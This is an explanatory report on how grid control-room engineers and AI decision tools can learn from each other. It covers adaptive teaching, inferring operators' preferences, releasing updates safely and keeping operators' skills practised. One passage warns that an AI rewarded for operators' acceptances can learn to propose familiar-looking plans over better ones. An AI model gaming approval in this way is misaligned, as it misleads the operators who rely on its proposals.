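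Annoyance matters because operators can ignore a tool they dislike. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier findings that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and other work in which people found ways around the restriction.

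People may also make worse decisions while the AI is teaching them. In the first experiment with adaptive help, people who saw only an explanation followed the AI's mistakes more often than people who also saw its recommendation, even though explanations seemed to help some of them learn. An engineer could likewise reason carefully from a wrong explanation to a wrong switching action. The AI should therefore simulate the engineer's choice before anyone carries it out and warn of any breach it finds.

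The benefits are also uneven. In the experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people who enjoy demanding thinking gained 0.39 from explanations alone, compared with 0.26 for the others. A design that raises the average could still do little for some engineers, so the company should check how each engineer performs without the AI.

### When to switch the teaching off

An engineer in an emergency needs the best available remedy, the main reason for it and its known risks, all at once. Koster saw TenneT's operators concentrate entirely on the immediate problem during serious congestion. They had no time to explore, and extra information about long-term issues hindered them. Koster had to save questions for quiet moments.

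The AI should stop teaching when the time left before the decision is shorter than the review and exercise would take together, when the grid has already breached a safety limit, or when other urgent alarms are waiting. The engineer should be able to switch teaching off at any time without giving a reason. Once off, teaching should stay off until the whole incident is over, including during short lulls between overloads.

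The engineer can still learn from the incident later. The AI can save the state of the grid, the forecasts, the options on the screen and the engineer's choice, and replay them after the shift, though the start of the next shift may be better after a hard night. Hamouche and colleagues suggest pausing the replay at the points where the operator had to trade off aims such as efficiency and resilience.

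To get a prediction free of hindsight, the company can give the saved case to an engineer who was off duty, pause the replay just before the decision and ask what they would do. The engineer who was on duty cannot give such a prediction because they know how the evening ended. The two can then compare their reasoning before either looks at the AI's. This also gives practice to engineers who missed the storm.

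## Letting the AI learn from operators

The AI can also learn from the incidents that engineers discuss after a shift. Engineers' choices reflect knowledge that nobody wrote into the software, such as how much extra load they will tolerate to avoid a complicated switching plan. An AI can learn from operators by copying their actions, comparing the options they choose with those they reject, inferring the goals behind their decisions, or letting them steer a search.

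### Copying actions and inferring goals

The simplest method is imitation learning. The company records the grid's state and what the operator did, then trains the AI to predict the action from the state. Mussi and colleagues suggest that an AI could start by analysing operators' manual actions, then propose similar ones and perhaps carry them out.

A log of operators' actions usually leaves out the reasons for them. Suppose an engineer avoids substation 8 for a week because a repair crew has phoned to say it is working there. The log shows only that the engineer kept choosing substation 5, so an AI that learns from it may keep avoiding substation 8 after the crew has left.

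An AI can also learn to imitate a person in order to predict them instead of replacing them. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with a cooking game in which one version of the AI used imitation to update a model of how its partner played. It then trained for five minutes to support that partner better. A grid AI could use a similar model to predict which remedies an engineer will reject, and look for others sooner.

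Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would make an operator's decisions sensible. In one approach, the AI guesses how much the operator cares about each goal, calculates the best plans for those goals, and compares them with the operator's own plans. If the operator's plans average two switching actions a day and the AI's average five, the AI raises the penalty for switching and recalculates its plans.

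Goals can apply in situations missing from the log, such as the first summer with a new solar park. But different goals can explain the same behaviour. An engineer who rarely orders redispatch may want to save money or may dislike the phone calls. CORDIS lists a 2024 paper by Poiani and colleagues on using demonstrations from less expert people to reduce this ambiguity.

Mussi and colleagues warn that the method needs a lot of computation and depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. Some versions assume the expert's decisions are optimal, while others allow for mistakes but take longer to compute. CORDIS reports no trial in which operators used AI4REALNET's version.

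### Learning from choices between options

A tool such as GridOptions can learn from each choice that operators make between its strategies. Suppose the AI gives every strategy a cost,

*C* = *aL* + *bS*,

where *L* is the highest line load in per cent, *S* is the number of switching changes, and *a* and *b* are the weights it has to learn. A common model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that the operator picks strategy 1 over strategy 2 as

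*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*C*₁ − *C*₂)).

If the costs are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as strategy 1 becomes cheaper. The AI looks for the weights that make the operator's actual choices as probable as possible. Its objective is to maximise

Σ log *Pᵢ*,

where *Pᵢ* is the model's probability for the option the operator chose in comparison *i*.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer chooses 40 times between a plan with a lower load and a plan with one fewer switching change. In 20 of these choices, avoiding the change adds 4 percentage points of load, and the engineer accepts the extra load 16 times. In the other 20, it adds 8 points, and the engineer accepts it 10 times.

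Sixteen acceptances to four refusals are odds of 4 to 1, so *b* − 4*a* = log 4, or about 1.39. Ten to ten are even odds, so *b* − 8*a* = 0. Solving these gives *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 2.77. To this engineer, one switching change is therefore as bad as 8 points of extra load. If avoiding a change added 6 points, the model predicts that the engineer would accept about two times in three.

The choices have to include different trade-offs. If the engineer had accepted 4 extra points all 20 times and made no other choices, the AI could infer only that the engineer considers a change worse than 4 extra points, and the true figure could be 5 or 50.

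The weights can also fail outside the conditions in which the AI learned them. In the earlier GridOptions example, one strategy had a highest load of 92% and four changes, and another had 99% and one change. The first strategy's three extra changes add 24 points and its lower load subtracts only 7, so the model gives a 99.7% probability that this engineer would pick the second, even though a 99% load leaves almost no margin for forecast error. The formula also treats a rise from 60% to 64% the same as a rise from 97% to 101%. A designer should include the forecast's uncertainty in the formula and make the thermal limit a fixed rule, so that the AI cannot learn to accept an overload in exchange for fewer changes.

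### Steering a search for sectors and grid layouts

Operators can also guide the AI while it is still looking for options. AI4REALNET's interactive method for designing airspace sectors uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that generates a batch of candidates, ranks them, and generates the next batch around the better ones. A supervisor could influence the ranking by preferring maps in which a busy crossing point lies well inside a sector. CORDIS says the method gives people transparency and control, but mentions no test with air traffic supervisors.

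Supervisors shouldn't have to teach the AI rules that the company already knows. *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013), a survey of methods for dividing airspace into sectors, describes a program that did not yet require sectors to be connected and compact. Some of its sectors were in separate pieces or had very irregular shapes, and according to the survey, controllers would be very uncomfortable working with them. Adding those two rules to the program is quicker than having a supervisor reject fifty maps with sectors like these.

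For power grids, Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, tested a search that uses rankings. It first generates 100 varied layouts whose generation cost is within 5% of the cheapest. Someone ranks them, and the program compares the top ten with the whole set. For each switch, it calculates

weight = share of all layouts with the switch closed − share of top-ranked layouts with it closed.

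If a switch is closed in 50% of all the layouts but in every top-ranked one, its weight is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The next search looks for a low weighted total, so it tends to close that switch. If another switch is closed in 80% of all the layouts but only 30% of the top-ranked ones, its weight is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5, and the search tends to open it. The program also mixes in random weights so that it keeps exploring.

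Bannmüller and colleagues simulated the feedback with six formulas, so no operators took part. Each formula represented something that an operator might want or that the simplified grid model leaves out. On a standard test grid with 118 connection points, the guided search typically found better layouts than the first search for three of the formulas, including the one for lower overloads, but brought no improvement for the other three. On a smaller grid with 57 points, it also did better at including a required set of switching actions and at finding layouts that operators could reach one switch at a time.

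On both grids, the search failed to learn a preference for staying close to the normal layout, although TenneT's operators and the engineer in the example above both have this preference. The first search deliberately spreads its layouts out, so few are close to normal, and the ranking can only promote layouts that are in the batch. A company could add the normal layout and some small variations of it to the first batch.

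Operators won't rank 100 layouts during a shift. When the researchers cut the number to ten, with three at the top, the typical result was slightly worse and the best layouts no longer appeared. They also tested only one moment, with a fixed load, whereas operators have to plan for a whole day.

### Experiments in which people and AI adapt to each other

Few co-learning experiments so far have used an AI that learns. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that only seven involved mutual adaptation and only 11 observed more than one episode of work. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) counts 69 of 77 studies as promoting co-learning and mutual adaptation, but in at least one of the 77, a person played the robot.

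In that experiment, 31 people rescued earthquake victims in a simple computer simulation (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022, *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*). Each worked with a "robot" that a researcher secretly controlled from a script. Halfway through the first run, a second earthquake struck, and the robot kept using its outdated information about the buildings. Before the second run, 16 participants did two exercises in which the robot reported on its actions and the participant wrote an if-then rule to correct it. The other 15 went straight to the second run.

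Afterwards, all 16 people who had done the exercises could explain how the robot behaved after an earthquake, compared with six of the other 15. But their teams did not perform better, and they did not feel that the teamwork was smoother. Both groups improved in the second run, but the robot had learned nothing from them. It followed a script that made it respond correctly to the earthquake whatever rule the participant had written. Only a quarter of those who did the exercises identified exactly what knowledge the robot lacked, so an AI that actually used their rules would often have received an imprecise one.

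A follow-up, *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025), studied 45 participants working with a programmed robot. Twenty-three did activities such as explaining things to the robot and reflecting on obstacles, while the other 22 learned only from experience. Eighteen of the first group learned how to tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with eight of the second. The first group also reported a higher mental load (9.7 against 6.6 on a 20-point scale), and their teams again performed no better. The researchers left the AI's own learning for later work.

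Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, tested an AI that adapts to people who are adapting to it. When two AI agents train together, they often develop signals that no other partner understands. The researchers avoided this by training in stages. They started with simple agents that each followed a fixed strategy, trained a set of partners to adapt to those, and then trained the final agent with the adaptive partners. In a cooking game, 25 people had to settle on a recipe with the AI without speaking. The agent did better than earlier methods and adapted during the rounds by using its memory of the game so far, so the result concerns short-term coordination and not lasting improvement.

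Biswas and colleagues point out that mutual adaptation can also become a cycle that never settles. Suppose the AI learns that an engineer prefers few switching changes and proposes fewer. The engineer finds the new plans too risky and asks for more changes, so the AI proposes more, which the engineer starts to reject. Keeping the AI fixed for several weeks at a time would let the engineer get used to how it behaves.

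Teams do not always improve by working together for longer. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an "AI" member did worse than all-human teams, even though a human expert was secretly playing the AI. The paper suggests that the all-human teams gained more from experience, but neither kind of team improved significantly over three sessions.

Short trials can also be misleading. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams for five weeks with one of two kinds of AI teammate. Teams with the "supportive" kind rated their collaboration lower than teams with the "cognitive" kind at first but higher by the end, so a one-week trial would have favored the cognitive design. However, these ratings were students' opinions of their teamwork, not measures of its results.

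No experiment described here shows that operators and a learning AI keep improving each other's work over months. To test this, a company could have experienced engineers work with the original AI, and engineers new to the AI work with the updated version. Comparing these pairs with the usual ones would show whether the engineers or the AI had improved, or whether they had only become used to each other.

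### Copied mistakes and conflicting preferences

An AI that learns from operators can learn their bad habits. For example, operators may still avoid a switch that once jammed, even though it was replaced years ago. Simulating the option they avoid can reveal some of these habits by showing whether it would have worked better. But if the operators and the simulator both use the same wrong thermal limit for a line, the simulation won't reveal the mistake.

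The AI may also learn from its own output. In the earlier example of the North control room, engineers used the AI's remedy for 276 of 300 overloads (92%). If the AI then trained on all 300 as examples of human judgement, it would mostly be training on its own proposals, and would become more confident without learning anything new. Training only on the other 24 cases would avoid this, but three engineers handled 18 of them, so the AI would mostly learn those engineers' preferences.

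Approval is also weak evidence of what an operator wants, because an operator with 30 seconds to decide may accept any plan that looks familiar. An AI that treats each acceptance as a success can learn to propose familiar-looking plans even when a better one exists. Moghaddam and Alipour note that interacting with the AI can also shift people's preferences, which makes its influence harder to separate from the operator's judgement.

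Shifts can also disagree with each other. Suppose the day shift considers a switching change as bad as 8 extra points of load, while the night shift considers it only as bad as 2. An AI that learns equally from both would settle on about 5. If avoiding a change added 5 points, the AI would predict that engineers have no preference, when the day shift would clearly accept the extra load and the night shift would refuse it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) lists such conflicts among the reasons feedback can make an AI worse.

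Separate weights for each shift would predict operators' choices better, but the grid would then carry more risk at some hours simply because different people were at work. How much load to accept is a matter of company policy, so the engineers and their managers should settle any disagreement between shifts that the AI reveals. Individual settings are safer for presentation, such as how many options appear on the screen.

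### When a more accurate AI makes the team worse

Operators learn from experience which of an AI's answers to trust, and an update to the AI can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) with online workers who had to decide whether objects were defective. Workers could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer for no pay. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

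Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. The teams did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but if it did, they did worse than they would have with the less accurate version.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The table shows two invented updates to a grid AI, each of which raises the number of saved overloads it solves from 80 to 85 out of 100.

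| Update | Solved of the old version's 80 successes | Solved of its 20 failures | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 6 | 99% |
| B | 68 | 17 | 85% |

Update B fails in 12 cases where engineers have learned to trust the AI, while update A fails in only one. Ordinary retraining does nothing to prevent failures like those in update B. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a model that predicts hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, its accuracy improved but its compatibility with the earlier version was only 40%.

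Developers can raise the score by changing what the AI minimises in training to

*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is an extra penalty for errors in cases the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much the extra penalty counts. In tests on data about reoffending, credit and hospital deaths, the researchers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Very high compatibility cost more.

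The online workers could judge the AI's answer only by remembering its past mistakes. Grid engineers can also test it in their simulator, so an incompatible update should do less harm in a control room. But engineers in a hurry are most likely to skip the simulation for the kinds of overload that the AI has always handled well, where they wouldn't expect a new mistake.

People also tend to assume that their feedback has helped. Solomon and colleagues had 280 members of the public correct an AI that moved around a simple game board, then judge whether the updated version was better. In the group that received every update automatically, 65% of the updates improved the AI's average performance across 18 boards. Participants who compared the two versions on the board they had just corrected recognised only 42% of the updates that made the AI worse overall, while those who compared them on the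 board where their results differed most recognised 73%.

People could better judge whether the AI had improved on the corrected board by comparing the versions on that board, and they found both kinds of demonstration about equally satisfying. The participants weren't experts, and each "update" swapped in another ready-made AI. Even so, a dispatcher who has corrected one plan for a delayed express should also see how the update affects freight trains elsewhere.

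### Releasing updates safely

The company first needs a set of decisions that operators made without the AI's influence. It can collect these by hiding the AI's proposal in some cases until the operator has decided, and it can add the results of its yearly tests of unaided skill. The records should include the operators' reasons and anything they learned by telephone, and each operator should contribute about equally. The company should keep some cases out of training to test later versions of the AI.

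These decisions show what operators prefer but aren't always right. If an engineer's remedy fails in the simulator, the AI should not learn to copy it. The set also needs new cases every year as lines, solar parks and the company's rules change.

The AI should not change while it is in use. The company can collect feedback for a few months, train a new version separately, and run the old and new versions on the same saved cases. The company should review each case that only the old version solves, because one new failure that could start a blackout matters more than several small improvements. If the new version passes, the company can test it on current conditions by running it in the background for a few weeks without showing its proposals to operators.

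Each release of the AI should have a number and a date, and the company should be able to return to the previous version within minutes. A quiet week is a better time for a release than the start of the storm season. The company should record which version produced each proposal. Otherwise it can't tell whether engineers rejected a plan because of the latest update or an older fault.

Before an engineer works with a new version of the AI, a short briefing should show where it differs most from the old one, including any cases it handles worse. A statement such as "It now handles two-substation overloads better, but it underestimates line 7 when the battery is charging" would help an engineer decide when to check the AI, which "The AI is now 5% more accurate" would not. Bansal and colleagues warn that developers can't always summarise a change in understandable terms, and that experts may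 not have time to relearn the system after frequent updates. If the company can't explain an update in a briefing, it should delay the release or have engineers simulate every proposal until they know how the new version behaves. An engineer who returns from three weeks' leave needs the same briefing before approving anything.

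## Keeping operators practised and motivated

Engineers learn from a briefing how the AI has changed, but they don't get practice at finding remedies themselves. In the North control room of the earlier example, the average engineer found 25 remedies a year before the AI was introduced and two a year afterwards. The company has to replace that lost practice deliberately, and keep the job interesting enough that engineers take the practice seriously.

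### Ways to practise

Engineers can practise a task by doing it by hand on the live network at set times, working through simulator drills, attending refresher sessions on the procedure, or rehearsing the task mentally. Manual operation is the most realistic because it includes telephone calls and faulty measurements, but it only covers problems that happen to occur, whereas a simulator can produce a blackout on request. Mental rehearsal is the cheapest method and can be done during a quiet night shift.

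Frank and Kluge compared three kinds of refresher in their experiments with 240 engineering students. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which took up to four minutes and at least 13 steps, such as opening a valve and waiting for a tank to fill. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour:

- The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual.
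- The test group had a single attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it.
- The rehearsal group never ran the plant. They put the steps in order, filled in gaps and looked for errors in a faulty sequence.

A fourth group had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes each group made.

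| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Last steps depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three tasks combined, refreshers significantly reduced mistakes, and practice worked significantly better than the test. The test and the rehearsal were about equally effective. But when the last steps depended on a temperature, the rehearsal group produced almost none of the gas the plant was meant to purify (an average of 0.6 litres, compared with 106 for the practice group and 160 for the test group). Rehearsal may help people remember a list of steps but prepare them poorly to choose the right steps when these depend on conditions in the plant.

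The practice group had four attempts and a manual, while the test group had one attempt, so the difference may just reflect repetition. Frank and Kluge still suggest that a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although they say all three sessions lasted about 30 minutes. For a control room, several simulator attempts with the right answer at hand seem more useful than a yearly exam, which shows what engineers can do but gives them little practice.

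The students were novices with two hours of training, and the experiment lasted only weeks. Starting up a plant also has a correct order of steps, whereas an engineer with an overloaded line has to search for a remedy. The results are therefore better evidence that refreshers help than they are of how often engineers need them.

Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that unused skills stay in memory but become harder to retrieve as newer knowledge competes with them. If the theory is right, a short refresher could restore much of what an experienced engineer seems to have lost but would do little for a recruit who never learned the task. A review by researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that even minor refreshers have an effect.

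Some refresher training has moved from the laboratory into industry. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tried two formats for refreshing teamwork skills in chemical and pharmaceutical plants, and both showed potential to counteract skill loss. The virtual-reality format led to fewer errors and faster responses in emergency scenarios. Grid control room operators also need teamwork skills, but these differ from the skill of finding a switching action.

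### What the rules already require

Grid operators, air traffic controllers and pilots all have to train regularly, but few of the rules require them to practise without automation.

In North America, the reliability standard PER-005 requires grid companies to list the real-time tasks their operators perform, train them for those tasks and review the training every year. Companies responsible for the most critical operating limits must also provide emergency training with a simulator or similar technology. Another standard, EOP-005, requires yearly training in restoring the grid after a blackout. But PER-005 requires a company to verify only once that an operator can perform each task, unless the task changes, so the company can still comply if the operator later loses the skill.

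The European Union's guideline on electricity transmission system operation requires continuous training for staff who run the grid in real time, including training on the job and in a simulated control room. The grid company decides most of the content, so it could hold every session with the AI switched on.

Under EU rules, an air traffic controller may not go more than 90 days in a row without working in a position for which they hold an endorsement, and must work a minimum number of hours there. Refresher training has to cover abnormal and emergency situations. However, the working-time requirements are based on time in the position, so a controller who spent those hours approving an AI's proposals would meet them without making an unaided decision.

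Pilots have the most specific rules on manual practice. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. A grid company could copy this approach by naming the tasks that engineers must practise with the AI off.

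### A yearly practice plan

The plan below is for one engineer in the North control room. No experiment has established the right number of hours for grid engineers, so the last column marks which figures are assumptions.

| Activity | How often | Hours a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated overloads without the AI | Monthly, 30 minutes | 6 | Fifteen minutes each, as in the fallback plan; the interval is an assumption |
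| One live overload solved before seeing the AI's remedy | Every two months, 15 minutes | 1.5 | Assumption |
| Team exercise in which the AI fails during a storm | Twice a year, 4 hours | 8 | Assumption |
| Restoring the grid after a blackout | Yearly, 8 hours | 8 | The yearly interval follows EOP-005; the length is an assumption |
| Mental rehearsal of fixed procedures | Monthly, 15 minutes | 3 | Assumption |
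| Test of unaided skill with 20 overloads | Yearly, 5 hours | 5 | Number of cases from the audit example |

The plan takes 31.5 hours per engineer a year, or about 2% of a 1,600-hour working year. The drills and live cases give each engineer 30 unaided attempts a year, compared with 25 before the AI. For all 12 engineers, the plan takes 378 hours, roughly a quarter of one full-time post. The company has to add these hours to the rota, or the drills will be cancelled in the first busy month.

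Monthly drills may be too infrequent, since students' accuracy in James Henry's distillation experiment halved within two weeks. The company could give six engineers a drill every two weeks and the other six a drill every month, then compare them in the yearly test. With 120 attempts in each group, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more, such as 85% against 70%, but that is enough to show if monthly drills are much too infrequent.

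Drills should also vary, because practising a few familiar failures may not prepare engineers for others, as the tests of airline pilots suggested. The AI can help by drawing cases from the whole grid, with more from areas where an engineer has had little practice.

The company should schedule practice rather than leave it to individual enthusiasm. In research described by INSEAD Knowledge, learners who could use AI whenever they liked learned less and practised less. The researchers recommend monitoring people's motivation to train as well as their improvement.

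### Manual practice on a live network

The six live overloads per engineer add up to 72 a year, about a quarter of North's total. In the earlier example, engineers working alone relieved 85% of overloads and the AI 97%. If the engineers' remedies were applied directly to the grid, about 11 of the 72 would fail, compared with about two if the AI handled them all.

The company can avoid most of those extra failures by choosing cases with enough time. Suppose line 7 will trip at 14:20 and a switching action takes two minutes. The AI has a remedy ready at 13:40 but doesn't show it. The engineer has until 13:55 to find one, and the AI simulates it before anyone sends a command. If the simulation shows that the engineer's remedy would fail, 23 minutes remain to start the AI's remedy instead. Researchers at INSEAD suggest a kind of alert that would suit this arrangement because it flags an important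 decision without giving the solution.

The exercise still carries some risk, because a second line may fail at 13:50, when the company could already have relieved the first overload. The exercise should stop at the first new alarm and never start during a storm or when the grid could not withstand another failure.

Practising on a simulator copy of the live grid is safer than practising on the grid itself. The AI relieves an overload at once, and the engineer works on the copy as if nothing had been done. The copy preserves the day's real conditions, and mistakes on it can't cause an outage. However, it leaves out the phone calls, the equipment that responds slowly and the knowledge that the result matters. Nobody has shown that practice on the live grid maintains the skill better, so a cautious company could use copies for most cases and keep live practice for what the copies leave out.

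A railway has more freedom to let dispatchers practise manual control, because its signalling keeps trains apart. A dispatcher could run a whole region by hand for an hour on a quiet Sunday and cause only a few delays.

### Training with simulated callers

AI can also reduce the staff time needed for training. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system for training emergency call-takers in Nashville. Training one recruit can take up to 720 hours of individual instruction, which keeps an experienced call-taker away from real calls. In the system, a trainer chooses an incident and a type of caller, and a language model plays the caller over the ordinary telephone equipment. Software then checks whether the recruit followed the centre's rules, such as asking for the address early.

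Over six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions. Trainers found that a variety of callers mattered more than the extra kinds of incident the developers had expected to need, because a heart attack reported by a calm caller requires different skills from one reported by someone who is panicking and speaks little English. A similar system could simulate a neighbouring grid company that refuses a request or a fire officer who does not know what the lines are called.

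Chen and Ma translated 1,651 requirements into formal rules and used the language model only for narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker had asked for an address, rather than to judge a whole call. On real calls, their system agreed with experts about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the best version that relied on a language model alone. A grid company could similarly check whether an engineer simulated a remedy before ordering it.

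Harder scenarios lowered trainees' scores, and the feedback at first mainly listed what they had done wrong. After the developers added what each person had done well, trainees finished 89% of hard sessions, up from 76%. Trainees also blamed the system for their own mistakes in 28% of error reports, so staff at the centre check the recordings before anyone changes the software; making a drill easier whenever people complain could remove the part they need.

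Unlike most AI training tools, the system is in regular use at a working emergency centre. But Chen and Ma did not measure whether people handled real calls better afterwards, and people can finish more sessions without becoming more skilled.

### Autonomy, competence and connection

According to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people find work motivating in itself when it meets three needs. Autonomy means having a real say in what they do and how. Competence means feeling effective, which depends on seeing results. Relatedness means having ties with other people and mattering to them.

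An engineer who chooses a remedy, sees the load on line 7 fall and talks it over with a colleague meets all three needs within half an hour. If the AI does the work and the engineer only watches, the engineer has little to choose, no result to take credit for and less to discuss. Mussi and colleagues argue that current decision-support systems often give operators more monotonous monitoring and make them less engaged, and that operators may lose interest if they cannot see what their contribution achieved. They base this on earlier research in a perspective article and did not test the claim in a control room.

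Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymous conversations a week and commented on the AI's behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

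The tutors found the work repetitive, and several called it boring or tedious. Seven of the eight said in the first workshop that they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. They also felt cut off from the students, although helping students was why the job mattered to them. They felt free to decide how to do the work, so oversight seems to have frustrated their needs for competence and connection more than their need for autonomy. A grid engineer might have less autonomy, because an overload needs review right away.

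In week 9 the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and message students. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to change the AI's instructions. Filtering made the work more stimulating, and sharing created some sense of community. Ratings of competence rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues concluded that a better interface could not fix this unless people could continuously see the effect of their work.

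The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, and several changes happened at once. The tutors also reviewed conversations afterwards, whereas an operator can see a line's load change within minutes. The closest equivalent to the tutors' work in a control room is correcting the AI. An engineer who explains why a remedy was unsuitable, then sees the AI keep proposing it for another six months, is in much the same position as the tutors. The company could tell each engineer what happened to their comments, including those it decided not to use.

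### What grid operators say

There is little evidence from grid control rooms. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) used a questionnaire to survey 15 operators at Nordic transmission companies. The operators said that a more volatile grid required more active balancing work. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had previously worked with too many tools and outdated systems.

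According to *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), the questionnaire had 20 questions and reached operators through a contact person at each company. Some contacts never replied, and the companies keep the number of their operators confidential, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The 15 operators who answered may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. The questions covered attitudes to tools and changes in the job, so the answers do not show whether automation reduces motivation or skill.

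Judging by the operators' answers, wind and solar power seem for now to be creating work faster than automation removes it, so the worry that the job will become passive is about the future. Svensson also interviewed 18 specialists in grids, hydropower and nuclear power, half of whom had worked as operators. One from the grid sector expected "a more withdrawn role in everyday tasks" and thought that operators would then have trouble stepping in when something failed. According to another comment, operators now get much of their training during ordinary work, because they still make the decisions. When the AI makes them, that training will disappear unless the company pays for a substitute.

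*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024), a manufacturing study, found that training with a partly automated AI led to better motivation, engagement and skill acquisition. It addressed the concern that highly automated systems leave workers slower and less accurate at detecting defects when they have to step in. The result is a reason to try partial automation when training grid operators, but inspecting products is simpler than running a grid, where one decision affects the next, so the study doesn't show how much recruits would gain.

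### Ten criteria for a good job

*Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) offers a way to examine an operator's job before AI is introduced. It takes ten criteria from two established accounts of work design and describes what high, medium and low ratings would look like when people work with AI. The table shows the high and low ratings for a grid engineer.

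| Criterion | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | The engineer sees which customers a remedy kept supplied | The engineer never learns what a remedy achieved |
| Identity | The engineer handles congestion from planning to review | The engineer approves one step in the AI's process |
| Task variety | Different problems need different approaches | The engineer mostly watches the AI |
| Autonomy | The engineer chooses aims, timing and method, and can override the AI | The AI fixes the options and the order of work |
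| Feedback | The AI shows promptly how well the engineer did | Feedback is late or hard to understand |
| Skill variety | The job needs analysis, negotiation and knowledge of equipment | The job needs one narrow routine |
| Problem solving | The engineer develops remedies, and the AI supplies none | The AI supplies finished remedies that are hard to change |
| Complexity | The grid problem is demanding, but the AI's output is clear | There is nothing to think about, or the output is too complex to interpret |
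| Information processing | The engineer searches for and interprets data | The engineer reads a finished conclusion |
| Specialisation | The job needs deep knowledge of the grid | General knowledge is enough |

TenneT's GridOptions tool, which offers operators several strategies, would probably get a medium rating for problem solving. Raising it to high would mean hiding the strategies, and the grid would suffer if the operators' own were worse. A company that maximised all ten ratings would make the job interesting but leave the AI doing very little. It could sensibly start with feedback and significance, because it can improve both by showing engineers the results of their work, without making the AI less accurate.

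The criteria come from AI4REALNET and remain untested. Hamouche and colleagues describe them as conceptual and were still developing interview guides and observation methods in 2025. The project's results listed on CORDIS in March 2026 included their paper but no trial of the criteria.

In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues propose that designers first analyse what the task requires, then assess how each possible AI function would affect the person's role, and assign functions only after defining a role that makes psychological sense. This could prevent the operator's job from becoming the collection of leftover tasks that Bainbridge described, because designers would reject a function that would ruin the job before anyone paid for it.

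### The operator as director

The "director" described by Mussi and colleagues would have this kind of role, instructing AI agents instead of watching a single system or approving its proposals. On a stormy evening, an engineer might tell one agent to keep line 7 below 90% until 20:00 without affecting the hospital's supply, and ask another to find the cheapest redispatch in case the wind drops. The engineer might then compare their plans, notice that both rely on the same substation, and tell one agent to find an alternative.

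The role would give the engineer choices and responsibility for a whole problem, which should help with autonomy and competence. But it would not preserve every skill, because a director practises setting goals and judging plans while the agents find the switching actions. If all the agents stopped at 18:30, the engineer would know what the grid needed but might not find a remedy within 15 minutes, so directors would need the monthly drills as much as anyone.

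No published trial in a grid, railway or air traffic control room has compared operators who direct AI with operators who approve its proposals. Picault and Goubet (2026) come closest in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*. At the French grid company RTE, they are developing AI agents for grid studies, in which analysts test whether the network can withstand expected conditions. An expert asks a question, a planning agent breaks it into steps, and once the expert approves the plan, other agents run the simulations. In preliminary tests, an agent completed a multi-step analysis of single failures on standard test grids and on RTE's full-size grids.

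These studies support planning, so an expert has far more time than an operator facing an alarm. As of July 2026, RTE had not yet done its evaluation with users. The expert's role could easily shrink under this design. If the planning agent's plans are nearly always good, the expert will mostly approve them and go back to monitoring instead of directing. A company could guard against this by having the expert state the goal and the main constraints before any agent proposes a plan.

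### When involvement is make-work

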